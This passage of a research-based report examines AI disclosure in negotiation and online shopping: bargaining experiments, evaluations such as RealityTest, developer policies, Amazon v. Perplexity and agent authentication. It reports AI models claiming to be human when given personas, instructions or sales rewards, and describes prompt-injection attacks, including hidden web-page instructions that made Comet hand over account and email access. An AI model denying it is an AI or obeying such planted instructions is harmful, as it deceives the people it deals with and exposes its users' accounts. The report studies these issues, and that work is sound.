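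*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of this game, 350 with another person and 348 with a bot. The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives an occasional lapse and punishes repeated defection. About half of the players in each group were told the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and the rest were told the opposite. This separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what players thought the partner was.

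Players cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. But telling players they were facing a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bot's advantage. The drop was not significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and lasted to the end, even though the bot kept cooperating. Telling another 190 people that they would probably do better if they treated the bot like a human made no difference.

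The bot also adapted to its partners. It began by expecting the payoff from mutual cooperation and lowered that expectation whenever their choices left it with less. People defected more against disclosed bots, so these bots lowered their expectations further and became less likely to seek a cooperative solution. An AI agent that learns from past negotiations could similarly become tougher with people who bargain hard against it.

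These games took place in 2017 and 2018, and the bot could not talk. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports a newer laboratory experiment in which 126 people chatted with GPT-5.2 before playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against it. Cooperation was high, so conversation may reduce the penalty. However, the games between humans used for comparison came from an earlier experiment, and the study varied how often people chatted but did not vary what they believed about their partner.

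### Distrust or exploitation?

People might cooperate less with an AI because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and they decide to take advantage of it. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues tested both explanations with nine experiments in which the AI cooperated about as often as humans had.

The clearest test was a trust game. The first player could end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Each point was worth two cents. Among second players, 79% expected a human partner to trust them with the decision, and 83% expected an AI to do so. But when their partner did trust them, 75% shared the points with a human and only 34% shared them with an AI.

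The table shows this result beside those of three games in which both players chose at the same time.

| Game | Points if both cooperate | Points if one defects (defector / other) | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 70 each | 100 / 0 | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 70 each | 100 / 0 | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 70 each | 100 / 20 | 69% | 56% |
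| Stag hunt | 100 each | 50 / 0 | 86% | 80% (not significant) |

In the first three games, a player gains 30 points by defecting against a partner who cooperates. In the stag hunt, the same choice loses the player 50 points, and people treated humans and AI much the same. This supports exploitation as the main explanation. In a further game, players who exploited a kind partner also felt less guilty if the partner was an AI. Other players still exploited the AI in the trust game after reading that it earned money for an institution. They may have felt that nobody would miss the money, because an institution is not a particular person.

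This behavior varies by country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma in Japan (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). In the trust game, 66% of Japanese second players shared with a human and 56% with an AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Japanese players who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Losses measured in the United States are therefore a poor guide to negotiations in other countries.

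### When the AI decides for a real person

In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games. An early 2023 version of ChatGPT made some of the decisions on behalf of a participant, whose payment depended on the outcome.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split ten units of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. People offered 4.81 units on average when a human would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would respond on a human's behalf. In the trust game, 74% trusted a human and 62% trusted ChatGPT. Cooperation also fell from 56% to 49% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 76% to 70% in the stag hunt. Exploitation cannot explain the drop in the stag hunt, because people gain nothing there by defecting against a cooperative partner.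 Distrust probably contributed, since participants also rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans.

In one version of the experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate to an AI. They delegated 38% of decisions when the other side would know and 41% when it would not. People who expect disclosure to hurt them seem to have a weak preference for concealment.

### Do people notice an undisclosed AI negotiator?

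Very few experiments have had people negotiate with a real AI without telling them it was one. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues came close with a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which they told 160 players that their bot partner was human. They checked that players remembered what they had been told, but the paper doesn't report how many suspected a bot. Players cooperated more when told their partner was human, so many of them must have believed it.

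Dvorak and colleagues tested something closer to everyday uncertainty. Some of their participants knew that the other person might have delegated to an AI, but not whether they had. These participants generally expected others to delegate, yet they offered, trusted and cooperated about as much as people who knew they were dealing with a human. If they had weighed the chance of meeting an AI, their behavior should have fallen between how people treat a known human and how they treat a known AI, so a general awareness that AI may be present was apparently not enough to change how they treated the other side.

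The researchers then showed 647 other people pairs of decisions and paid them a bonus for correctly picking ChatGPT's. In most of the games they did no better than chance, but they were right 56% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, where ChatGPT always cooperated. When they also saw a short written reason for each decision, they beat chance in four of the five games, because ChatGPT's reasons sounded more technical. Negotiators who exchange messages would have similar clues, but newer models can write more casually. The group chats of Yan and colleagues suggest that many people would miss an agent instructed to write that way.

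There seems to be no published experiment in which unsuspecting people bargain over a price in their own words with a current AI agent and then say whether they noticed it was an AI.

### Visible reasoning in hiring negotiations

In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI agent reveals some of its thinking. The agent, built on GPT-4o, played a hiring manager who bargained with a job candidate over salary and a start date. In the "high transparency" version, it sometimes showed the candidate its internal reasoning. This is closer to disclosing the agent's intent than its identity. The researchers did not vary whether candidates knew they were dealing with an AI.

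Each side scored points for the terms it obtained. A salary of $100,000 gave the manager 6,000 points and the candidate none, while $120,000 did the reverse. A start on August 1 gave the manager 2,400 points. In the high-stakes version, a start on June 1 was worth just as much to the candidate, so one side's gain was always the other's loss. In the low-stakes version, June 1 gave the candidate only 800 points, so both sides could gain by trading a later start for a higher salary. For example, switching from June 1 and $110,000 to August 1 and $115,000 would raise the candidate's score from 3,800 to 4,500 and the manager's from 3,000 to 3,900.

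The research included 2,000 conversations with simulated candidates and customers, also built on GPT-4o, and a parallel study with 290 people. Both covered the two hiring negotiations and three other situations. In the simulated hiring negotiations, the candidate's personality mattered most. Agreeable candidates scored fewer points, and the AI manager's traits made little difference. With real people, the manager's traits mattered more than the candidate's personality, and visible reasoning had especially strong effects. It lowered points in the high-stakes version but raised them in the low-stakes version, perhaps because seeing what the manager cared about helped candidates find a better trade. In both versions, people who saw the reasoning felt less successful and thought the manager was less truthful.

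In another of the situations, an AI sales agent had a reason to hide that a product did not suit the customer. When human customers could see the agent's reasoning, an AI rater judged the agent more truthful, but the customers judged it less truthful. They may have been reacting to motives they would not otherwise have seen. Relying on simulated customers would have been misleading, because in the simulations visible reasoning lowered the AI rater's truthfulness score.

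These results are tentative. Each situation had 58 human participants, divided among five versions of the agent, and the method of analysis does not produce significance tests. Only nine of the 116 people in the hiring negotiations scored low on agreeableness, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect of that trait.

### Who gains from disclosure and who pays

Disclosure can help the counterparty but hurt the principal, or it can hurt both. The games of Dvorak and colleagues illustrate both cases, because ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players got 5 units if both cooperated, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 8 and left the other with 1. In the stag hunt, both got 8 if both cooperated, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 5 and left the other with 1. The table combines these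 payoffs with the cooperation rates to give each side's expected average payoff when ChatGPT decided for the principal.

| Game | What the counterparty believed | Counterparty's payoff | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | A human is deciding | 6.32 | 3.24 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | An AI is deciding | 6.53 | 2.96 |
| Stag hunt | A human is deciding | 7.28 | 6.32 |
| Stag hunt | An AI is deciding | 7.10 | 5.90 |

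In the prisoner's dilemma, the counterparty gained 0.21 units from knowing it faced an AI, and the principal lost 0.28. Both lost in the stag hunt because some people gave up a good outcome to protect themselves from an AI that would have cooperated.

Whether a negotiator gains a fair advantage from knowing that the other side is an AI depends on how they use that knowledge. Suppose a tenant's AI agent bargains with a landlord over the rent. A landlord who knows this can ask the tenant to confirm the terms, in case the agent has misunderstood its instructions. The landlord can also stop treating long, patient messages as a sign that the tenant badly wants the flat, since an agent can write them with little effort. Both uses are fair because they correct a mistaken assumption.

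A landlord is harder to defend if he rejects an offer of £1,450 from the tenant's AI agent that he would have accepted from the tenant in person. The tenant then pays more only because of who delivered the offer. The players whom Godazgar and colleagues labeled AI were in the tenant's position, since neither their abilities nor the rules set them apart from other players.

Giving an AI agent worse terms is harder to defend when its user has trouble bargaining without it. A company that uses agents to save on wages can treat worse terms as a cost of doing so, and nobody owes it a generous offer. But a tenant may use an agent because of a disability or because they speak little of the landlord's language. Saying that this tenant could have phoned is a poor reply, because bargaining for themselves may get them a worse deal than the agent gets, even after the penalty.

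It is fair for a principal to lose money through disclosure that it would have earned only because people falsely believed its AI agent was human. For example, a customer may accept a higher price to spare a friendly salesperson's feelings, but an AI agent probably has no feelings to spare. Some of the sales that the loan company lost when its bot disclosed that it was an AI may have depended on the same false belief.

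Disclosure can also expose the principal to tricks. In prompt injection, someone slips an instruction into a message to make an AI follow it instead of its principal's orders. Vaccaro and Curhan report that this tactic appeared in a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. A counterparty who uses it to make a tenant's agent accept a bad lease is cheating, even if the agent disclosed that it was an AI.

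Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare concealing a bot to blind orchestra auditions, where musicians play behind a screen so that prejudice cannot affect the choice. They point out that prejudice against a machine is not an injustice to the machine. But the comparison is stronger when the bot bargains for a person, because that person bears the loss from the prejudice. The comparison still has a weakness, because everyone at a blind audition knows about the screen. A bot cannot ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree in advance to a general policy that allows it.

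Commenting on that experiment for Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt instead hoped that people would have a right to know they are dealing with an AI in most situations, or at least when the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. A negotiation over rent, wages or a loan can easily cause material harm, so this right would cover the landlord even when disclosure costs the tenant money.

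## Do AI agents say what they are when asked?

AI agents often fail to say that they are AI, even when asked directly. Most of the models tested answer truthfully when they have not been given a role. Once a business gives a model a name or a job, many of its answers become evasive or false, and almost all models hide the truth when instructed to. A landlord who asks whether a tenant's messages come from software may therefore get a false "no".

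In March 2026, Gausen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute proposed "disclosure by design", under which a model would always say that it is an AI when someone sincerely asks, whatever role a business has given it. It would not have to volunteer the fact. An agent called Dana could keep the name and even answer a question about Dana's childhood, because the question only implies that Dana is human. But if someone asked directly whether it was human or an AI, it would have to answer truthfully, even during a role-playing game. It could then offer to resume the game.

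Gausen and colleagues chose disclosure on request over regular reminders because reminders spoil games and companion chatbots for people who already know they are talking to an AI. They compare disclosure on request with interface labels, such as a line of small print under a chat window, and with provenance tools, such as inaudible watermarks in synthetic speech, which let software check where a recording came from.

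| Method | Who has to provide it | Who can remove it | Does it work on a live call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface label | The business that uses the agent | The same business | Rarely, because most calls have no screen |
| Provenance tools | Developers, together with whoever checks for the marks | Anyone who switches to a voice generator without marks | Not reliably, because checking live audio is difficult and costly |
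| Disclosure on request | The developer of the model | In theory, no business that uses the model | Yes, if the listener asks |

People on a call can also learn that they are talking to an AI agent from an announcement at the start, which some laws require, but the business has to include it. The signatures that identify agents to websites don't help a person on the phone.

### The Institute's evaluation

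The main advantage of disclosure on request is that a business cannot remove it. To see whether current models came close to disclosing this reliably, Gausen and colleagues tested six of them in text: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 Next 80B and Hume's EVI. They wrote 20 versions of the question and 35 system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) and ran each combination ten times, for 7,000 cases per model. GPT-4o and EVI also answered spoken questions.

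GPT-4o sorted the answers into three groups: disclosure, if the answer clearly said that the speaker was an AI; denial, if it claimed to be human or denied being an AI; and ambiguous, if it was vague or joking. The disclosure rate is the share of answers classed as disclosure. Some of the answers were GPT-4o's own, but its labels matched those of human graders on 198 of the 200 answers they checked.

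| System prompt | Disclosure rate in text |
|---|---|
| A helpful assistant | Near 100% for most models, much lower for EVI |
| A person with a name, age and sex | Below 50% for most models |
| The same, with an order to stay in character | Lower still |
| The same, with an order not to admit to being AI | Below 1.5% for every model |

The researchers also added a sentence telling the model to disclose that it was an AI whenever someone asked. The disclosure rate stayed below 25% when another instruction forbade disclosure.

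The second row matters most for ordinary businesses. A company that names its agent Dana to sound friendly might find that the agent denies being software, even though the company didn't want it to. However, the personas in this test were private individuals rather than company representatives, and each conversation was a single question in English.

The models are also out of date. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, a month before the proposal appeared. But businesses could still build agents on it then, so customers may encounter an old model long after the developer removes it from its own app.

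### Newer measurements

*RealityTest*, the Institute's follow-up, tested conditions closer to commercial use. It gave 17 text models and six speech models roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about disclosure. It then asked them direct questions about what they were, which people had written or recorded in five languages. The table shows some of the estimated disclosure rates.

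| Model | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.6% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-Audio | Not tested | 56.9% |
| Grok 4 | 41.3% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.5% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | Not tested |
| Mistral Large | 7.8% | Not tested |

Across all the graded answers, about 45% disclosed that they came from an AI, 35% claimed to be human and 20% did neither. More capable models did not always disclose more often. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, disclosed more often than Opus. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 suggests that a developer can change this behavior greatly between model generations.

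How often models disclosed that they were AI also depended on the situation. They did so 35% to 40% of the time in customer service and 22% to 29% of the time in unsolicited calls and messages, the kind of contact Dana made with the bakery owner. The rate was lowest in dating and scam scenarios, at 23% or less, although the instructions didn't tell the models to hide anything.

The exact wording of the question explained more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI only about 40% of the time when asked with the least effective wordings. When the researchers repeated the same question in a fresh conversation, they usually got the same kind of answer. A customer who gets an evasive reply may therefore do better to rephrase the question than to repeat it.

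The researchers then varied the instructions for the three best models of each type, testing only in English. With no assigned role, the models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of cases. A role lowered this to between 52% and 78%, and an order never to admit to being AI lowered it to between 3% and 27%. A single sentence in the instructions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate from nearly 90% to below 5%. Longer conversations had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose more often in one scenario and less often in another.

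Models seem to hide their identity mainly because they are following the role. *Self Transparency Failures in Expert Persona LLMs*, a summary of a study by Alex Diep, reports how models posing as professionals responded when asked where their expertise came from. They disclosed in 60.1% of cases as financial advisors but in only 24.1% as neurosurgeons. Explicit permission to disclose raised the overall rate from 23.7% to 65.8%. These questions were indirect, so disclosure by design would not require the models to disclose in reply. The study also defined disclosure more loosely, and its revised version, *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), counts a reference to training data or a denial of human experience. A business that wants an honest agent can still apply the finding simply by writing permission to disclose into the agent's instructions.

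Instructions and rewards, as well as roles, can lead a model to hide that it is an AI. Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* tested eight flagship models on agent tasks. All eight concealed that they were AI when the instructions told them to. Seven also claimed to be human without any such instruction when the task rewarded it. This is worrying for sales, because hiding its identity helps an agent meet a sales target whenever disclosure would put customers off, as it did in the loan experiment.

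These rates will change as developers replace their models. OpenAI had removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT before *RealityTest* appeared, and it introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. There seem to be no published disclosure rates for the newest models.

### How much an answer is worth

An admission is close to proof, since few people would claim to be an AI. A claim to be human is weaker evidence. Suppose that 10% of counterparties are AI agents, that every person who is asked says "I'm human", and that agents say so 35% of the time, as in *RealityTest*. Then:

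P(AI | "I'm human") = (0.10 × 0.35) / (0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.037

The answer lowers the probability that the counterparty is an AI from 10% to 3.7%. That is much more useful than the unaided judgments in Yan and colleagues' group chats, where a verdict of "human" would lower it only to 9.4%. But asking hardly helps if businesses tell their agents to hide the truth. If those agents claim to be human 95% of the time, the probability falls only to 9.5%.

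### What developers' policies require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from using its models to convince people that they are dealing with a human. Consumer-facing chatbots and agents must also disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. They don't have to name Anthropic or the model.

These rules bind the business, but they don't guarantee what the model will say. Claude Opus 4.6 usually obeyed an order to hide its identity, though the policy would forbid a business from giving that order to a sales agent. Anthropic monitors how customers use its models and can suspend those it catches breaking the rules. The duty to disclose at the start covers "consumer-facing" agents, so it may not apply to calls like the one the bakery owner took as a business. The ban on posing as a human is not limited to consumer-facing agents.

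OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. Developers include businesses that build agents on the models. In the February 2025 version, "Do not lie" was a user-level rule, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. User-level rules rank below a developer's instructions, so a business might have been able to override this one. The February 2025 version doesn't settle what a current model should say when someone asks whether it is an AI, because OpenAI has revised the document several times since. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a revision on October 29, 2026.

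### Whom disclosure on request would protect

Even a model that always told the truth would help only people who think to ask. Gausen and colleagues accept this and give the example of kidnapping scams, in which criminals clone a family member's voice and demand a ransom. A parent who hears a child crying for help is unlikely to ask whether the voice is synthetic.

If people ask directly 31% of the time, as in *RealityTest*, and 45% of such questions lead to disclosure, direct questions would reveal the AI in only about 14% of conversations. The figure would be lower for scams and dating, where people asked directly less often and models disclosed less often. People on dating apps may avoid asking because they don't want to insult a real match.

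Gausen and colleagues reply that the rule would still make fraud harder. A criminal would have to risk the AI being asked or work to suppress its answer, and public campaigns could teach more people to ask. The first argument does not hold for the models in these tests, because a criminal can suppress the answer by writing one sentence. It would be stronger if developers made disclosure hard to override.

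A fraudster could then switch to another model. Several of the models in the two evaluations are open-weight, so anyone can download them, retrain them and run them without the developer's supervision. Gausen and colleagues present disclosure on request as one safeguard among several and do not claim that it would stop every fraudster. But if most models followed a disclosure rule, people might come to believe that AI always admits what it is, and they would then be more likely to believe a fraudster's agent that denied it.

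The rule would most help customers of ordinary businesses, because those businesses use well-known models and don't want to retrain them. It would prevent the accidental denials that happen when a company gives its agent a name, and stop companies from ordering their agents to lie.

### Proposed remedies

Gausen and colleagues reject the simplest solution, a fixed phrase that would make any model identify itself. People would have to know the phrase, it would work less well for those who speak other languages, and attackers would know exactly what to train a model to ignore. They suggest four other methods, all of which developers already use for other safety rules:

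- Rewarding honest answers: people or other models rate answers to questions about identity, and the model learns to give the kind that score well. It might learn to begin every reply with "As an AI", which would annoy users without making it more honest.
- Written principles: the developer includes a rule about disclosure in a set of principles that the model uses to criticize and correct its own answers during training. The rule is easy to read and change, but may not cover unusual cases such as role-play.
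- Adversarial training: the model practices on instructions designed to make it hide its identity. It should learn that a business may choose its name and tone but may not make it deny being AI.
- Output filters: separate software detects a question about identity and blocks an evasive or false reply. Developers can update a filter without retraining the model, but attackers may find wordings that it misses.

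The paper does not test any of the four, but the results of *RealityTest* suggest that developers should train and test them on questions from real people, which were far more varied than questions written by a model. A filter that recognizes only "Are you an AI?" would miss many of the ways customers ask. A developer can prevent a business from switching the filter off if it runs on the developer's own servers, but not if the business has downloaded the model.

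## Can shops and other software recognize an autonomous buyer?

Shops can recognize some AI agents, but an agent that runs in a customer's own browser can look almost exactly like the customer. Suppose the bakery owner tells an agent to buy 20 kilograms of almonds at the lowest price. The agent opens a shop's website, logs in to the owner's account, compares products and pays. The shop knows whose account, card and address were used, but not whether a person chose the almonds. The owner knew less than this when Dana called, because a voice and a name did not reveal whom Dana was acting for.

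### What a website sees

A website receives only requests for pages, so its operator has to infer from a few clues who or what sent them.

| Clue | What can reveal an agent | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The request comes from a data center, where few people shop | An agent in the customer's browser uses the customer's home connection |
| Browser identification | The browser names itself in a line of text, the user-agent string | The browser's maker can write anything there |
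| Login and cookies | A new visitor has no history with the shop | The agent uses the customer's account and its history |
| Timing and behavior | Pages open faster than anyone could read them, or clicks come without mouse movement | An agent can slow down, and people who use screen readers or autofill also behave unusually |

The user-agent string was unreliable long before AI agents. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, explains that many sites give some browsers a worse version of a page, so browser makers copy one another's strings. Chrome's string includes the names of rival software, and the browsers Vivaldi and Brave often send Chrome's string or something close to it. Network addresses can mislead too, because some operators of automated software route traffic through home connections.

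Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, shows how the clues can fail together. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group and four other organizations filed in support of Perplexity, explains that an ordinary browser and an AI assistant run on the customer's computer, while an AI model runs on Perplexity's servers. The assistant sends the model the customer's instructions and some information about the page. The model chooses the next step, such as a click, and the browser carries it out. Only the browser contacts the shop, using the customer's usual IP address and cookies. According to Search Engine Journal, visits by such browsers are often indistinguishable from ordinary visits with Chromium, the free software on which Chrome and Comet are built.

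A shop that relies on these clues also risks turning away people. Suppose agents place 500 of 100,000 orders, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of human orders. It would flag 475 agent orders and 995 human orders, and few shops would accept losing about two human orders for every agent order they stop.

### The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves in its shop. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) gives Amazon's account of how Perplexity broke this rule. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed that the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser was using the shop while the browser identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon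 blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Perplexity also declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025. It accused the company of computer fraud for not disclosing when its AI tool, Comet, was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1980s federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

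Amazon won at first, when Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity on March 9, 2026 to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. She followed an earlier ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook had blocked it and sent it a warning letter. The order never took effect because the appeals court paused it, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17.

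On August 4, the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges.

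Much of the argument in court was about who was in control. Amazon's lawyer argued that the customer could not be acting alone, because the agent stops working without a connection to Perplexity's servers. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the customer's computer without those servers, and Amazon would probably object just as much. But the post also warns that traffic from a customer's computer does not always reflect the customer's wishes, since a company could use the browser to send requests the customer never asked for.

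The ruling did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. The judges ruled only on access under the hacking laws and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw (2026) reports. On September 10, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

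Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. In the complaint, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The case is back in the lower court, where Amazon can argue that its terms require agents to identify themselves.

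A shop could bring such a claim against customers as well as software companies, because the customers are the ones who agreed to the terms. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now sue people who use Comet. He worries that people could face serious legal risk if they had to check what every website allows before visiting it.

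Amazon also blocked Meta's shopping agent Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, complaining that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them. The block shows that a shop with Amazon's resources can recognize some agents that don't identify themselves, at least until the makers change those agents.

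### Should an agent have to identify itself?

Amazon argues that it needs to know which visitors are agents so that it can protect customers. Kaba's letter says that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option and doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. The letter also cites the risk of prompt injection. In a demonstration by the browser company Brave, a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page, and instructions on that page made Comet hand over access to the user's Perplexity account and email.

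Identifying the agent would not have prevented that attack, but it would let a shop take precautions only with customers who use agents, such as asking them to confirm an expensive order by text message.

Perplexity replies that customers should be able to choose their own software. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quotes the company as saying, "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user". PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) summarizes the company's appeal, in which it argued that Amazon's theory would let platforms use criminal law against competing products that people choose to install. Perplexity also says that Amazon wants to protect its income from advertising and upselling. An agent can skip the sponsored products in Amazon's search results, and Amazon has developed its own shopping agent, Buy for Me.

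Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which restaurants know about and can refuse to work with. The comparison doesn't quite fit Comet, because a delivery app places orders as a separate business while Comet uses the customer's own account. Comet is more like a personal assistant who shops with an employer's login, and few people would expect the assistant to tell the shop. But unlike a human assistant, an agent may obey instructions hidden in a product photo. A popular agent also serves many customers, so one flaw in it could affect thousands of accounts at once.

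Identification also has risks for the customer. Educated Guesswork describes a hotel whose page contains a hidden message telling the agent that the customer has changed their mind and wants a big suite. A hotel that knew which visitors were agents could show the message only to them, so no human visitor would notice and complain. It could also quote agents a higher price, much as people offered less to players labeled AI in the bargaining game.

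The main obstacle is that Amazon wants agents to identify themselves partly so that it can refuse them. Perplexity would lose access if it complied, so it has an incentive to conceal its agent, much like a seller whose customers hang up on AI. A rule that let shops ask agents to identify themselves, but not refuse them just for being agents, would remove much of this incentive. Amazon would probably oppose such a rule because it wants the right to decide whether to deal with agents at all.

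### How agent authentication works

A user-agent string is easy to fake in both directions. Comet can present itself as Chrome, and a criminal's program can present itself as a well-known shopping agent. Agent authentication solves the second problem with a cryptographic signature. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that engineers from Cloudflare and Google helped write, works roughly as follows:

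1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret, and only that key can produce its signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature but not to make one.
2. The company publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
3. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign a short text that includes the shop's domain name, the time and an expiry time. It sends the signature with the request, along with the location of the directory.
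4. The shop, or a security company that filters its traffic, gets the public key from the directory and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed text, or if someone copies the signature and uses it at another shop or after it expires. A random number in the signed text can also let the shop detect a second use before then.
5. If the signature is valid, the shop knows which company's key signed the request. It then decides whether to let the agent browse, let it buy, or turn it away.

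The payment networks add information about the purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, builds on the same kind of signature. It distinguishes an agent that is only browsing from one that is ready to pay, and lets the agent pass on details that help the shop recognize the customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a substitute number, called a token, that is tied to a particular agent and to the customer's consent. A stolen token should therefore be much less useful to a thief than a stolen card number.

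In 2025, OpenAI began signing the requests of its ChatGPT agent, and Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon's cloud business offered ways to check such signatures. Amazon's cloud business also began offering signatures to customers who build agents, so Amazon is developing technology that its own shop could use to recognize them. Few purchases involved such signatures at first. In December 2025, Visa counted only hundreds of completed agent transactions with its partners.

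Forter's figures for late November suggest that many agents still bypass these schemes. Most orders placed by agents went through shops' ordinary pages, and the busiest agent was Muse, which, according to Amazon, did not identify itself in September. But agents can also sign requests on ordinary pages, and the figures don't measure signatures directly, so the share of signed orders is uncertain.

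### What a signature proves

A valid signature is good evidence of which company runs the agent, as long as nobody has stolen the private key. It is much weaker evidence of anything else a shop might want to know.

| What the shop wants to know | Signed request | Signed request with an agent payment token |
|---|---|---|
| Which company runs the agent | Yes | Yes |
| For whom the agent is buying | No | Usually whose card it is, but not who gave the instructions |
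| Whether the customer authorized this purchase | No | Partly, if the token records a limit or an approval |
| What the customer told the agent to achieve | No | No |

Suppose the bakery's agent orders 200 kilograms of almonds instead of 20. The signature would be valid, and so would the payment token if the price was within the owner's limit. The same would be true if hidden text on a web page had taken control of the agent, because the software would still sign each request with the right key. A shop could reduce both risks by asking the owner to approve the final basket, but the purchase would then no longer be fully autonomous. Contract law determines whether the owner has to pay for a mistaken order.

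A missing signature does little to show whether a visitor is a person or an agent, because neither people's browsers nor agents that pose as people sign their requests in this way. Authentication helps a shop recognize agents that identify themselves and expose impostors that use their names, but it does not detect agents like Comet that present themselves as an ordinary browser. Shops can encourage agents to sign by offering those that do faster checkout or fewer security checks.

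### When an AI calls an AI

On the phone, an AI agent may also have to work out whether it has reached a person or another AI. In November 2026, Kumar and colleagues published a study of 1,000 randomly chosen calls made by voice agents from Observe.AI, their employer. A person answered 48.1% of the calls, voicemail 44.6%, an AI 6.9% and an automated company menu 0.4%.

The 69 AI systems that answered were all call screeners, assistants that ask who is calling and why before deciding whether to put the call through. In 17 of the calls, the screener repeated the name the calling agent had given. These were short conversations between two AI systems, possibly without any person listening. The rate comes from one company's calls and could be quite different elsewhere, since it depends on how many people have call screening on their phones.

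Most phone systems only distinguish people from machines, which suits a call center that wants to save its staff's time. An AI caller also needs to tell different machines apart, because it should leave a message on voicemail but explain its business to a screener that might connect it to the person being called.

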